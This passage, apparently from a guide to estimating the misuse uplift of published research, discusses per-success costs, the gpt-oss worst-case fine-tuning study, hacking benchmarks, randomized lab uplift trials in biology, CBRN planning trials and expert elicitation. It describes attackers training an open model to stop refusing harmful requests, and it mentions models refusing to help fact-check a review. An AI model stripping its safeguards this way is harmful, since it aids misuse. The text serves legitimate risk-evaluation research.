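A method that works once in a demonstration may not work often enough, cheaply enough or discreetly enough for an attacker to use. If every attempt has the same chance of success, the average cost per success is the cost of an attempt divided by that chance, so a method that costs $5 a try and works 2% of the time costs an average of $250 per success.

For password guessing, the natural measure is guesses per match. HashCat with the Best64 rules needed about 570 guesses for each RockYou password it matched, and PassGAN needed about 8,000 per match to reach the same total. Hitaj and Ateniese argue that the number of matches matters more than speed, since an attacker can run HashCat first and then continue with PassGAN. That is reasonable when guessing is fast. At a billion guesses a second, PassGAN's five billion guesses take about five seconds. If the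 website scrambles passwords with a deliberately slow method that allows only 10,000 guesses a second, they take almost six days, against ten hours for HashCat.

Estimating how much retries help requires the success rate for each target, because an average can be misleading. Suppose a hacking tool succeeds 50% of the time on half of its targets and 0.1% of the time on the rest, for an average of about 25%. If every target had a 25% chance, twelve attempts on each would break about 97% of them. The tool would actually break about 51%, because the extra attempts hardly help with the difficult half.

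In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) estimated that the larger of OpenAI's gpt-oss models would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking puzzles. They thought a wealthy group searching open-source code in private might be able to make that many attempts, but that the number would probably deter anyone trying to stay hidden on a live system.

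### How far a well-resourced user could push it

Attackers can modify a published method. They can train a downloadable AI model further, for example, so a test of the released version may miss most of the danger. Before releasing the two gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI therefore used further training to make the larger one as dangerous as it could in biology and hacking. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) covers whether attackers could raise the model to the company's "High" capability level in these fields, and whether its release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help towards creating a known threat.

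Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with machine-learning expertise and a computing budget of over a million dollars, who could improve an existing model but not build one like it from scratch. They first trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests. This matters because the released version had scored zero on one biology test by refusing to answer. They then trained it further on hacking exercises and on biology tasks in which it could use a web browser.

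After the biology training, the model generally scored higher than the open models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, but on some tests the difference was too small to distinguish from noise. It scored lower than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, and was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The hacking training brought little improvement. On the simulated networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 succeeded without hints. OpenAI had placed o3 below the "High" level and concluded that the specially trained gpt-oss was also below that level. In the version they presented at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, Wallace and colleagues judged the net new harm from releasing the model to be limited.

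Gpt-oss adds almost nothing compared with o3, but it adds a little in biology compared with other open models. For the imagined attacker, the open models are the better baseline, because anyone can download and retrain them, whereas o3 runs on OpenAI's servers behind safeguards. Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 without refusals to represent the most an attacker might get by tricking the model or splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking questions. If those tricks work poorly, the comparison with o3 understates what gpt-oss adds.

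There is also a bias in the opposite direction, because Wallace and colleagues didn't give the rival open models the same harmful training. Some of gpt-oss's lead may come from that extra training rather than from the model. A fair test of a published method would give one skilled team a fixed budget to improve it and the same budget to improve its best rival. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking also came out too late for some of the outside biology tests, so those tests compared gpt-oss with fewer open models than attackers had by the time of its release.

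Comparing each release only with the latest rival can also hide a series of small advances. If ten successive models each raise an attacker's chance of success by two percentage points, the total increase is 20 points. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend considering absolute risk as well. Someone assessing papers can do this by also comparing each method with a fixed baseline, such as the best tool available two years earlier.

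They also acknowledge that they may not have elicited the model's full capabilities, since their training data were limited and their software tools simple. Even a thorough negative result quickly becomes outdated. In 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed one of the UK institute's simulated attacks in three of ten attempts, where every other model had failed.

### Placing a result on a trend line

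A new method may be better than everything before it and still be no better than anyone should have expected. To check, an assessor plots the best earlier results on the same test against their dates, fits a line, and reads off the score it predicts for the new method's date. If the line is straight,

lead in months = (actual score − predicted score) / normal gain per month.

If the best scores have been rising by 2 points a month and the trend line predicts 140 for June, a method that scores 154 in June is seven months ahead. The line should be fitted without the new result, because including it would raise the prediction for June and make the lead look smaller.

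In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI applied this method to Anthropic's Mythos models. It combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and fitted a line to the index's rise since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

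Epoch AI found two reasons why some people had thought Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equal. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, while the organisations that received the model in April 2026 got a much stronger one. The best models also scored close to the maximum on several benchmarks, which left little room for them to differ, but newer, harder benchmarks showed the gap.

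These benchmarks mostly measure exploitation, the work of turning a known flaw into a break-in. Epoch AI had no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws, so it looked at how many flaws people reported. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws reported was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of the model to organisations that would look for flaws in their software. More searching finds more flaws even if the tool is no better, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money.

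The best evidence on that point came from curl, a heavily checked piece of open-source software whose maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the gain in finding flaws was unclear, and that the practical improvement was probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious. A single score for "cyber capability" would not have shown the difference between the two steps.

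A lead also depends on what is plotted on the horizontal axis. In *Claude Mythos #3*, the blogger thezvi argued that Mythos did not break the trend after accounting for its larger size and the time that had passed, although being able to build larger models again was effectively a break. Calendar time is the more useful axis for estimating when attackers will have a capability.

The lead can serve as a first estimate of T, the time until an equivalent method would have appeared anyway. If the faster voice were seven months ahead of its field, its eight extra thefts a year would total about five, and an interval as wide as the one for Mythos would run from two to nine thefts. Many papers don't need a trend line. PassGAN, for example, was behind FLA, which anyone could already use, so it had no lead to measure.

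### Why benchmark scores are weak evidence

Most benchmarks test a substitute for the harmful task, because testers don't want to build a weapon or break into a hospital. Wallace and colleagues describe most of their tests as benign proxies for the difficult steps. A model can do well on these tests without being able to carry out the work, and the gap between written answers and laboratory results is wide enough to need separate trials. A benchmark score alone also can't show whether the skill eases a bottleneck.

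Biology has the largest literature on this problem. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) reviewed the field's benchmarks, trials and safeguards, focusing on how far the measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk. SecureBio, which develops benchmarks, noted in its *2025 in Review* that all the leading AI companies had cited them, but that how scores translate into changes in real-world risk remained an open question.

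Saturation makes the scores still harder to use. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that the publicly described biology benchmarks had all saturated quickly, including some designed to capture practical laboratory skill. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) estimated that many tasks no longer separate stronger models from weaker ones, but that a group of difficult tasks still does. Recent gains were concentrated in that group, so an assessor should look at results on the difficult tasks before the overall average.

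A benchmark can also saturate well below 100%. ExploitGym, one of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's index, contains 898 real software flaws, but its makers estimate that only 60–70% of them allow the kind of break-in the test requires. A model that succeeds on 500 scores 56%, yet has solved about 86% of what is probably possible. ExploitGym also describes each flaw to the model and switches off standard security protections, so a high score shows skill at exploitation under easy conditions and does not measure the ability to find flaws.

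A good score shows that the method can do the task, provided it could not have looked up or memorised the answers. An assessor who had counted on that step to stop attackers then has to find another obstacle. To prevent lookups, Wallace and colleagues blocked websites that contained solutions.

A poor score can be stronger evidence than a good one, provided the testers tried hard. Wallace and colleagues treat failure on their hacking tests as strong evidence that a model lacks skills it would need to carry out attacks by itself, but success would not prove that it could. Testers also need to distinguish inability from refusal. Turner found that nearly every AI model he tried refused to help check the facts in his review because of the review's subject, and a careless tester could have recorded those refusals as a lack of knowledge.

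## Trials that compare people with and without the tool

Uplift is a gain in people's performance, so the most direct way to measure it is to give a tool to some people, withhold it from similar people and compare how well they do. Researchers have done this mostly with general AI models and mostly in biology. In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research organisation, ran the largest such trial in a real laboratory, with 153 novices. The trial tested whether AI models would help them with the kind of work involved in building a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials as stand-ins. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the design and results.

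### How a trial works

The participants represent the threat actor. Active Site had in mind an unskilled person working without help, so it accepted only adults with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. Readers can infer little about trained scientists from such a group's results.

Researchers then assign people at random to work with or without the tool. If people chose for themselves, the most enthusiastic might all choose the tool, and the comparison would partly measure their enthusiasm. In Active Site's trial, an independent statistician assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the internet group, using a program that drew on a public source of random numbers so that nobody could secretly influence the assignment.

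The rules for the control group determine what the tool is compared with. Active Site's internet group could use search engines, videos, textbooks and old forum posts, but could not message anyone or post a question, and the organisers blocked AI tools on the laptops and network. The AI group had the same resources plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone had already taken the same four-hour course in using AI.

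*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that people in the control group may secretly use AI and that the models may change partway through. In this trial, four people in the internet group admitted to occasionally using AI, though leaving them out changed none of the conclusions. The AI group also gained access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when they came out mid-trial.

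The task has to resemble the harmful activity without being dangerous. Active Site set five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, point out that the tool has little room to help if most of the control group can do the task. They also recommend dividing the work into segments that people can attempt even after failing an earlier one, because otherwise almost nobody reaches the later segments and the trial produces almost no data on them.

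Participants always know whether they have an AI model, but the people who score the results don't have to know who had one. In Active Site's trial, two couriers collected both groups' samples and shuffled them together before the assessors measured them.

Finally, the researchers register the main outcome in advance. Someone who makes five independent comparisons at the usual 5% significance level has a 23% chance of at least one false positive, and could present it as the finding. Active Site registered completion of the three core tasks (cells, DNA and virus) as its main outcome. It lowered the pass mark for virus production after the trial ended, but before the analysts knew who was in which group.

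### Adding a group for one paper

A trial that compares people using AI with people using none is too broad to show what one paper adds. The assessor needs three groups: one with ordinary tools, one with ordinary tools plus the best earlier tool, and one with ordinary tools plus whatever was released with the paper. The paper's marginal contribution is the difference in results between the last two groups. In a trial of PassGAN, for example, the second group would get the older password guesser FLA. These two groups also need equal training and practice time, or the trial will partly measure the training.

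If the authors released only the paper's text, participants should get only that text and have to build the tool themselves. Everyone should also have a current AI assistant, because real readers do. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a randomised study in which AI agents helped people reproduce published research faster and get past obstacles. The study covered 20 papers and had five participants, all co-authors, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Still, the result is a reason to expect that turning a paper into working software now takes less skill.

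*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends also testing the AI by itself. If a tool does as well alone as with a person, the person's lack of skill is no obstacle. This comparison needs no extra participants when a published method runs unattended.

Few papers could justify a trial like Active Site's. It cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year, one of its organisers wrote in an essay for METR, a group that evaluates AI models. The organiser added that most of the costs are fixed, and that once the participants are in place, it is straightforward to give them another model. An assessor might therefore add a paper's tool to a trial that someone else is already running, provided the group using the tool is large enough.

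### How many people a trial needs

In the Active Site trial, 6.6% of the internet group completed the core tasks. Suppose an assessor wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise from that baseline, with a two-sided test at the 5% level. If p0 and p1 are the success rates without and with the tool, and p̄ is their average, the number of people needed in each group is about

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p0(1 − p0) + p1(1 − p1))]² ÷ (p1 − p0)².

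The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection, which statisticians call power. For a rise of 15 percentage points, p0 is 0.066 and p1 is 0.216, so the top of the fraction is about 1.87, the bottom is 0.0225, and n is about 83. To detect a doubling, from 6.6% to 13.2%, the trial needs about 320 people in each group. Fisher's exact test, which Active Site used because so few people succeeded, needs slightly larger groups, about 97 people for the 15-point rise and 350 for the doubling.

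Researchers disagree about how strict to be. Vaccaro and colleagues want at least 95% power, because missing a dangerous tool is worse than raising a false alarm. *Principles and Guidelines* instead recommends stronger proof for claims of new effects, with a significance level of 0.5% rather than 5%. For the 15-point rise, the extra power increases the group size from 83 to about 137, and the stricter significance level increases it from 83 to about 142. A trial that did both would need about 210 people per group.

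The effect of a single paper is even harder to measure, because one paper usually adds less than AI as a whole. If 20% of people succeed with the best earlier tool and 25% with the new one, a trial needs almost 1,100 people in each group to detect the difference.

The assessor can reduce the number of attempts needed by testing only the step that the paper affects. In the invented fraud from earlier, the faster voice raised the whole attack's chance of success from 0.002 to 0.010. Detecting that increase would take about 1,460 attempts in each group. The faster voice also raised the chance of getting through the live conversation from 0.1 to 0.5, which would take about 20 conversations in each group to detect. If the method leaves the other steps unchanged, the assessor can then use the measured rate to calculate the whole attack's chance of success.

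Small trials also make ratios unreliable. Vaccaro and colleagues propose dividing the performance of people with AI by that of people without it. If nobody in the control group could do the task, the ratio is infinite, and they treat that as a warning that the tool has given people a new capability. But if none of 20 people in a control group succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%. A reader needs to know the number of successes and the size of each group before taking an infinite ratio seriously.

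### What the Active Site trial found

| Task | AI group | Internet group | P value (one-sided) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 81.8% | 77.6% | 0.33 |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.06 |
| Assembling DNA | 15.6% | 18.4% | 0.75 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18.2% | 11.8% | 0.19 |
| Measuring RNA | 10.4% | 6.6% | 0.29 |
| All three core tasks (cells, DNA, virus) | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.76 |

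Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had the internet but no AI. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 9.9 percentage points in favour of the internet group to 6.9 points in favour of the AI group. A rise of 15 points is therefore very unlikely for these people and these models, but a doubling of the completion rate is still just possible.

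The trial was too small because the work was harder than the organisers expected. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, at which 75 people in each group would have been enough. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few successes in the internet group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

AI came closest to a clear effect in growing cells, where the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average and with fewer attempts. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, 79.7% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without, a statistically significant difference. That comparison is weaker evidence than the main one because it excludes people who dropped out, and the dropouts from the two groups may have differed.

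After seeing how few people had succeeded, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Under this model, the probability that AI helps at all is roughly 85%. This estimate is useful but less reliable than one from an analysis planned in advance, and it assumes that results on one task are informative about the others.

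They also divided the tasks into smaller steps, and more of the AI group completed the step in 21 of 22 cases. Anyone who gets far in a task counts as a success at every earlier step, so these 21 leads aren't independent evidence. Still, the pattern suggests that AI helped people get started even when it didn't help them finish.

People in the AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, and those who used AI more did no better at growing cells. Both groups said YouTube was more helpful than any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to think it was helping them less, while people without it became more convinced it would have helped.

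### Bad advice or missing skill

Some people took the result as confirmation that AI cannot replace tacit knowledge. Others thought the models of mid-2025 were not good enough. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint project of SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) investigated by reading the participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models.

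They concentrated on assembling DNA because people can do the first step, choosing which pieces to join and by what method, entirely on a computer. Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. Only 12 completed the task. By that count, 44 people had a sound plan but failed in the laboratory, apparently because they lacked practical skill.

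According to the notebooks, however, many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong pieces and then used the wrong ones. In their final attempts, 27 people used the wrong pieces and another four used the wrong method. That left 29 who had started the practical work with a workable plan, so the success rate for that work could be as high as 41% (12 of 29) rather than 21% (12 of 56). Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given bad advice. They report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle badly worded questions better, so a new trial might find more uplift.

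If all 60 people had started with a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, roughly 25 people in the AI group, or 32%, would have completed the task. In the internet group, 18% did. The true figure for the AI group would probably be lower than 32%, because people who found the right plan despite bad advice were probably more capable. Another 17 people had a workable plan and still failed. The counts explain part of the trial's null result, but they come from one task and one group, so they can't show how large a part.

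The wider dispute is about how much inexperience limits misuse. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, also from SecureBio, object to treating all practical know-how as one obstacle. They estimate that a novice can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs years to learn to diagnose undocumented failures. They argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only the basic skills. As evidence that many people can acquire those skills, they mention the 7,500 students, some still at school, who compete each year in iGEM, an international contest in engineering living organisms.

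Romero-Severson and colleagues take the opposite view, that the main barrier for an untrained person is often skill rather than knowledge. Hong and colleagues suggest that people may learn some skills, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy, better from a demonstration than from text. That would help explain why participants valued YouTube highly.

The iGEM students show that beginners can learn laboratory work, but they generally have teachers. Active Site's novices had none, so their results are better evidence about a person working alone, and those results are mixed. More than half of the 76 people in the internet group grew cells, which the organisers had expected to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. But 71 of the 76 did not complete the core tasks after up to 156 hours in the laboratory.

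Much of the disagreement is about whether a given harm requires skills that take weeks to learn or judgement that takes years to develop. Someone assessing a paper should therefore say which of these the bottleneck requires. A clear paper could have helped the 31 people who had the wrong plan, but it would have done much less for someone whose cells kept dying.

### Why AI helped more at a computer

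A trial of computer-based tasks found a much larger effect with AI models of the same generation. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave questions and programming problems from eight benchmarks to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. People with AI got just over 17% right, compared with about 5% for those who had only the internet.

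Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times the accuracy, but 4.16 is a ratio of odds. Accuracy with the tool was about 3.4 times accuracy without it, a difference of 12 percentage points. Their confidence interval, converted the same way, runs from about 2.4 to 5.3 times. It barely overlaps with Active Site's interval for a typical laboratory task, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference between the trials. The age of the models doesn't explain it either, since both trials used o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.

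The more likely explanation is that the tasks differed. Participants at a computer succeeded by submitting a correct answer, which they could copy from the model. On one molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 49% and people using AI scored 25%, so many of them would have done better to copy more. In a laboratory, a person who has the correct answer still has to carry it out.

The questions were also different. Experts write benchmark questions and usually include the details a model needs, whereas Active Site's novices had to work out what to ask and notice when the answer was wrong. Batalis (2026) similarly notes in *What Did We Actually Measure?* that a model that can find mistakes planted in a published laboratory procedure may not be able to help someone work out why a real experiment failed.

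Zhang's trial also had weaknesses. Ten participants alternated between having AI and not having it, instead of being assigned at random, and the researchers could not rule out that some people used AI on other websites when they were supposed to work without it. That would make the measured uplift too small.

For one of the study's eight benchmarks, a long virology design problem, Zhang and colleagues gave both groups the main published paper on the subject. AI made no clear difference, with average scores of 53% with it and 58% without. They suspect that the paper had already supplied what people would otherwise have used AI to find. If so, a single paper can sometimes replace much of the help that AI gives. The evidence is thin, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions for this task and some models refused to answer. The trial also had no group without the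 paper, so it could not measure what the paper added.

### Pilots and trials of planning

The first laboratory trials were much smaller. At Los Alamos National Laboratory, Romero-Severson and colleagues gave ten employees with no laboratory experience a common three-day procedure with bacteria. Five had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. Three people with AI succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one without it. If AI made no difference, a lead at least that large would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. An expert also helped anyone who got stuck, so the results don't show what novices could have done alone.

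The pilot was more useful for showing how the help went wrong. An earlier version of ChatGPT kept telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that didn't have one. Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that such trials should focus on describing how people succeed or fail, rather than aim for statistical significance. Active Site's experience partly supports this, since the notebooks were more informative about the DNA task than the success rates were. But anyone estimating p1 − p0 still needs success rates.

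Other trials assess only written plans. In 2024 RAND published a study in which 15 teams planned biological attacks, some with only the internet and some with a language model as well. Experts found no significant difference in how workable the two groups' plans were. OpenAI's 2024 study of GPT-4 randomly assigned 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students to work with or without the model. With the model, accuracy was higher by 0.88 points out of ten for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither difference was statistically significant. Both studies tested models far weaker than today's, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

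*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest planning trial so far. Its 527 participants, who had little specialist training, each acted as a "red team" and planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks under supervision. One group had a pre-release AI model from the start, another never had it, and a third planned without it and then used it to revise their plans on a second day. Experts scored the plans without knowing who had used AI.

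This design separates help in writing a new plan from help in improving an existing one. The distinction is useful for judging papers because a reader skilled enough to use a technical paper may already have a plan. But no group revised its plan without the model, so some of the improvement on the second day may have come from the extra time rather than the model.

Gupta and colleagues counted a gain as material uplift only if it was at least a tenth of the scoring scale and statistically significant for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met that standard, and biology showed the least uplift of the four fields. The chemical plans fell short even though experts rated the instruction in 69% of the AI-assisted ones as at least equal to an expert's. A model can therefore give excellent instruction and still add little to what people find for themselves. After the developers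 added safeguards, the radiological results also fell below the threshold.

A strict standard makes a positive result more convincing but a negative result less so. To adjust for the number of comparisons, Gupta and colleagues also used a method that Vaccaro and colleagues warn can hide real risks. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend using an equivalence test to show that a tool adds nothing important. Researchers decide beforehand the largest effect they would consider negligible, then check whether the data rule out anything larger. On Active Site's core tasks, the trial could rule out a rise of ten points but not a rise of five. Anyone who reports that a trial "found no uplift" should therefore say how much uplift it could have missed.

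The experts in these studies scored plans that nobody carried out, so their scores cannot show whether the plans would have worked. The scores are still better evidence than a model's answers to a quiz, because they reflect what people actually do with the model.

### What trials miss

Most participants have been novices, but the people who gain most from a technical paper often have some training. The METR essay notes that teams of experts are hard to recruit and that success is hard to define when the work is new. OpenAI's 2024 study was an early trial that included experts, and Anthropic reported a trial with PhD-level biologists in its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. An assessor who has results only from novices should not assume that experts gain less. Experts have less to learn, but they are better at spotting wrong answers and asking useful questions.

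Real projects can also last much longer than a trial. Active Site's participants had eight weeks, while an attacker might have a year, so the trial makes novices look less capable than they might be. But Active Site also supplied the laboratory and materials and didn't require participants to combine the tasks into one continuous project, which makes novices look more capable. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

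The models also change faster than researchers can test them. Four new leading models came out while the Active Site trial was running, and Hong and colleagues published their results six months after it ended. The METR essay proposes running a trial about twice a year to check whether the cheaper benchmarks are still a good guide. It accepts some delay because a company can tighten the safeguards on a model it runs on its own computers. Researchers can't do that with a paper or with code that people have already downloaded, so a trial meant to inform the decision to publish has to finish beforehand. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using the results of earlier trials to predict a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores. Those predictions would be very uncertain, because there have been so few trials and their results differ so much between the computer and the laboratory.

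Finally, paid volunteers behave differently from determined attackers. Active Site's participants earned an hourly wage and a bonus for finishing, and the rules forbade them to study the subject outside their sessions. A determined person would study at night, try more tools and keep going after the eighth week. Such people might also benefit from a tool that does little for most users. Suppose a tool makes success nearly certain for 2% of people, all of whom would otherwise have failed, and has no effect on anyone else. It would raise the average success rate by about two points, or about 20 more successes per thousand people, but a trial the size of Active Site's would almost certainly miss the effect.

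## Expert judgement and forecasts

A trial large enough to detect the effect of a tool that helps only one person in fifty would be too expensive to run, and a trial of any size can't show whether criminals will adopt a method next year. An assessor has to put questions like these to people who know the field. Expert elicitation makes their guesses more useful by specifying exactly what they are estimating and recording how much they disagree.

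### How an elicitation runs

Many elicitations use a version of the Delphi method, in which specialists answer separately, see one another's answers and then answer again. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) ran a small pilot on how much AI models help a criminal gang create malware. They used a version called the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate).

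The organisers invited twenty people who worked on both cybersecurity and AI. Eleven accepted, but two of them could not attend and two more left halfway through, so only seven answered every question. The organisers split the panel into two groups, because people's opinions tend to be overlooked in groups of more than five, and put colleagues in different groups.

The question described an attack in which a gang sends tailored phishing emails to a large American company, gets into its systems, installs malware and steals data or money. The experts estimated only the malware step, assuming that the phishing had worked and that the gang could use the AI model without restrictions. To show the model's capability, the organisers used five puzzles from Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. The fastest human teams had needed between 7 minutes and five and a half hours to solve them. For each puzzle,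 the experts had to assume that it was the hardest one the model could solve. They also received a baseline from professional forecasters, who had put the gang's chance of success without AI at 25%.

The experts had seven and a half minutes per puzzle to read the material and write down a private estimate with a short reason. They then discussed the estimates for five minutes and had two and a half minutes to revise their own. Writing the first estimate privately makes it harder for a confident speaker to sway the rest. The discussion is meant to let people share evidence and find out whether they have understood the question in the same way, not to bring them to agreement. In this pilot, the organisers discarded two experts' answers after learning that they had misread the question.

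The remaining experts put the gang's chance at 30–35% with the models of the time, and at 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest puzzles. They disagreed widely. If no other step changed, a rise from 25% to 35% would make the whole attack 1.4 times as likely to succeed.

A good question also has an answer that somebody can check later, and that answer can depend on small details. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds. Days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, but the suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released them.

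The same survey asked about the cybercrime losses that Americans report to the FBI, which are easy to check because the FBI publishes them. The median expert expected $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. If rapid rather than slow progress across all of AI raises losses by only about half, the effect of a single paper will be too small to see in the total.

A narrower question suits a paper better. For the paper on faster voice cloning, an assessor could ask a panel how many of fifty office workers would believe a two-minute call in a colleague's cloned voice, made with the published code on an ordinary laptop. The panel would answer the same question for the best older software. Each member would give a most likely number and a range they are 90% sure contains the true one. Someone could later run the test, with consent, and score the panel's forecasts.

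### Combining the answers

Suppose three experts put the chance of a harm at 0.1%, 1% and 10%. Their mean is 3.7% and their median is 1%. Another common rule uses odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The assessor converts each probability to odds, multiplies the three together, takes the cube root and converts the result back:

(0.001001 × 0.0101 × 0.1111)^(1/3) ≈ 0.0104, or a probability of about 1.03%.

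This is the geometric mean of odds. The next table shows what happens to each rule when one expert takes a more extreme view.

| Answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 10% | 3.7% | 1% | 1.03% |
| 0.1%, 1%, 30% | 10.4% | 1% | 1.6% |
| 0.001%, 1%, 10% | 3.7% | 1% | 0.22% |

When an assessor pools three experts' probability estimates, one very high estimate can dominate the mean, and one very low estimate can pull down the geometric mean. The median doesn't depend on how extreme either one is. If any of the three experts might be right and the assessor can't tell which, the mean is the correct overall probability. If all three are looking at the same evidence and their errors scatter around the truth by similar factors, the median or the geometric mean is probably closer. The report should list the individual estimates alongside the pooled figure, which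 doesn't show how the choice of average affected the result.

Some evidence suggests that pooling forecasts improves accuracy. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 specialists and superforecasters predicted events related to threats to humanity. Once 38 of the questions had known answers, the institute scored the forecasts in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Taking the median forecast improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasters.

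Medians are awkward for estimating a paper's marginal contribution, though. Suppose one expert thinks the paper raises the chance of harm from 0.1% to 2%, another thinks the chance stays at 1%, and a third thinks it rises from 10% to 10.5%. The median rises from 1% to 2%, an apparent increase of one percentage point. But the experts' individual differences are 1.9, 0 and 0.5 points, with a median of 0.5. The assessor should therefore calculate p1 − p0 for each expert before pooling. Means don't have this problem, because the difference between the means equals the mean of the differences.

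When a forecast involves a chain of several steps, multiplying the panel's median for each step may combine one expert's pessimism about phishing with another's optimism about malware, producing a total that none of the experts believes. In their nine cyber risk models, Murray and colleagues instead calculate a range of totals from each expert's own answers and then mix those ranges, so disagreement between experts widens the final range.

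### The 2025 survey of biological risk

The Forecasting Research Institute has also run what it describes as the largest study of expert views on how language models might enable the use of biological weapons. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports the answers of 46 experts and 22 leading generalist forecasters. Twenty-seven of the experts knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and the rest knew one or the other. Everyone estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, first as things stood and then under thirteen hypothetical AI capabilities.

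The median expert put the baseline at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting experiments, and to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required companies that make DNA to screen customers and orders.

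The experts and generalists gave similar estimates of the risk, and their estimates rose in much the same way. Both groups expected the more worrying capabilities to arrive around 2030 or later. The institute and SecureBio then tested OpenAI's o3 and found that it already matched the top virologists, which most participants had not expected before 2030.

Two of the medians are hard to reconcile. An AI model could pass a written test without helping any novice in a laboratory, so passing should be less alarming than half of all non-experts being able to make influenza. Yet the median for passing was higher. Experts may have taken a high score as a sign that AI in general would be more advanced, which could also help trained biologists. A conditional forecast allows this reading because it estimates the risk in a world where the score has been reached, including everything else likely to be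 true of that world, without isolating the effect of the tested ability.

If a panel estimates the risk "if this paper comes out", some members will imagine a fast-moving field and count the effect of all its other papers. The assessor can instead ask them to compare the risk if the authors publish now with the risk if they withhold the paper for a year and everything else stays the same.

The conditional estimate of 1.5% also didn't match a later panel's forecast. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a survey that the institute began after o3 had passed the test. It asked about almost the same event in 2028, and the median was again 0.3%. The participants were different people and may not have known about o3's result, so the two figures don't clearly contradict each other, but the difference is still a reason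 not to treat 1.5% as a settled view of the present risk.

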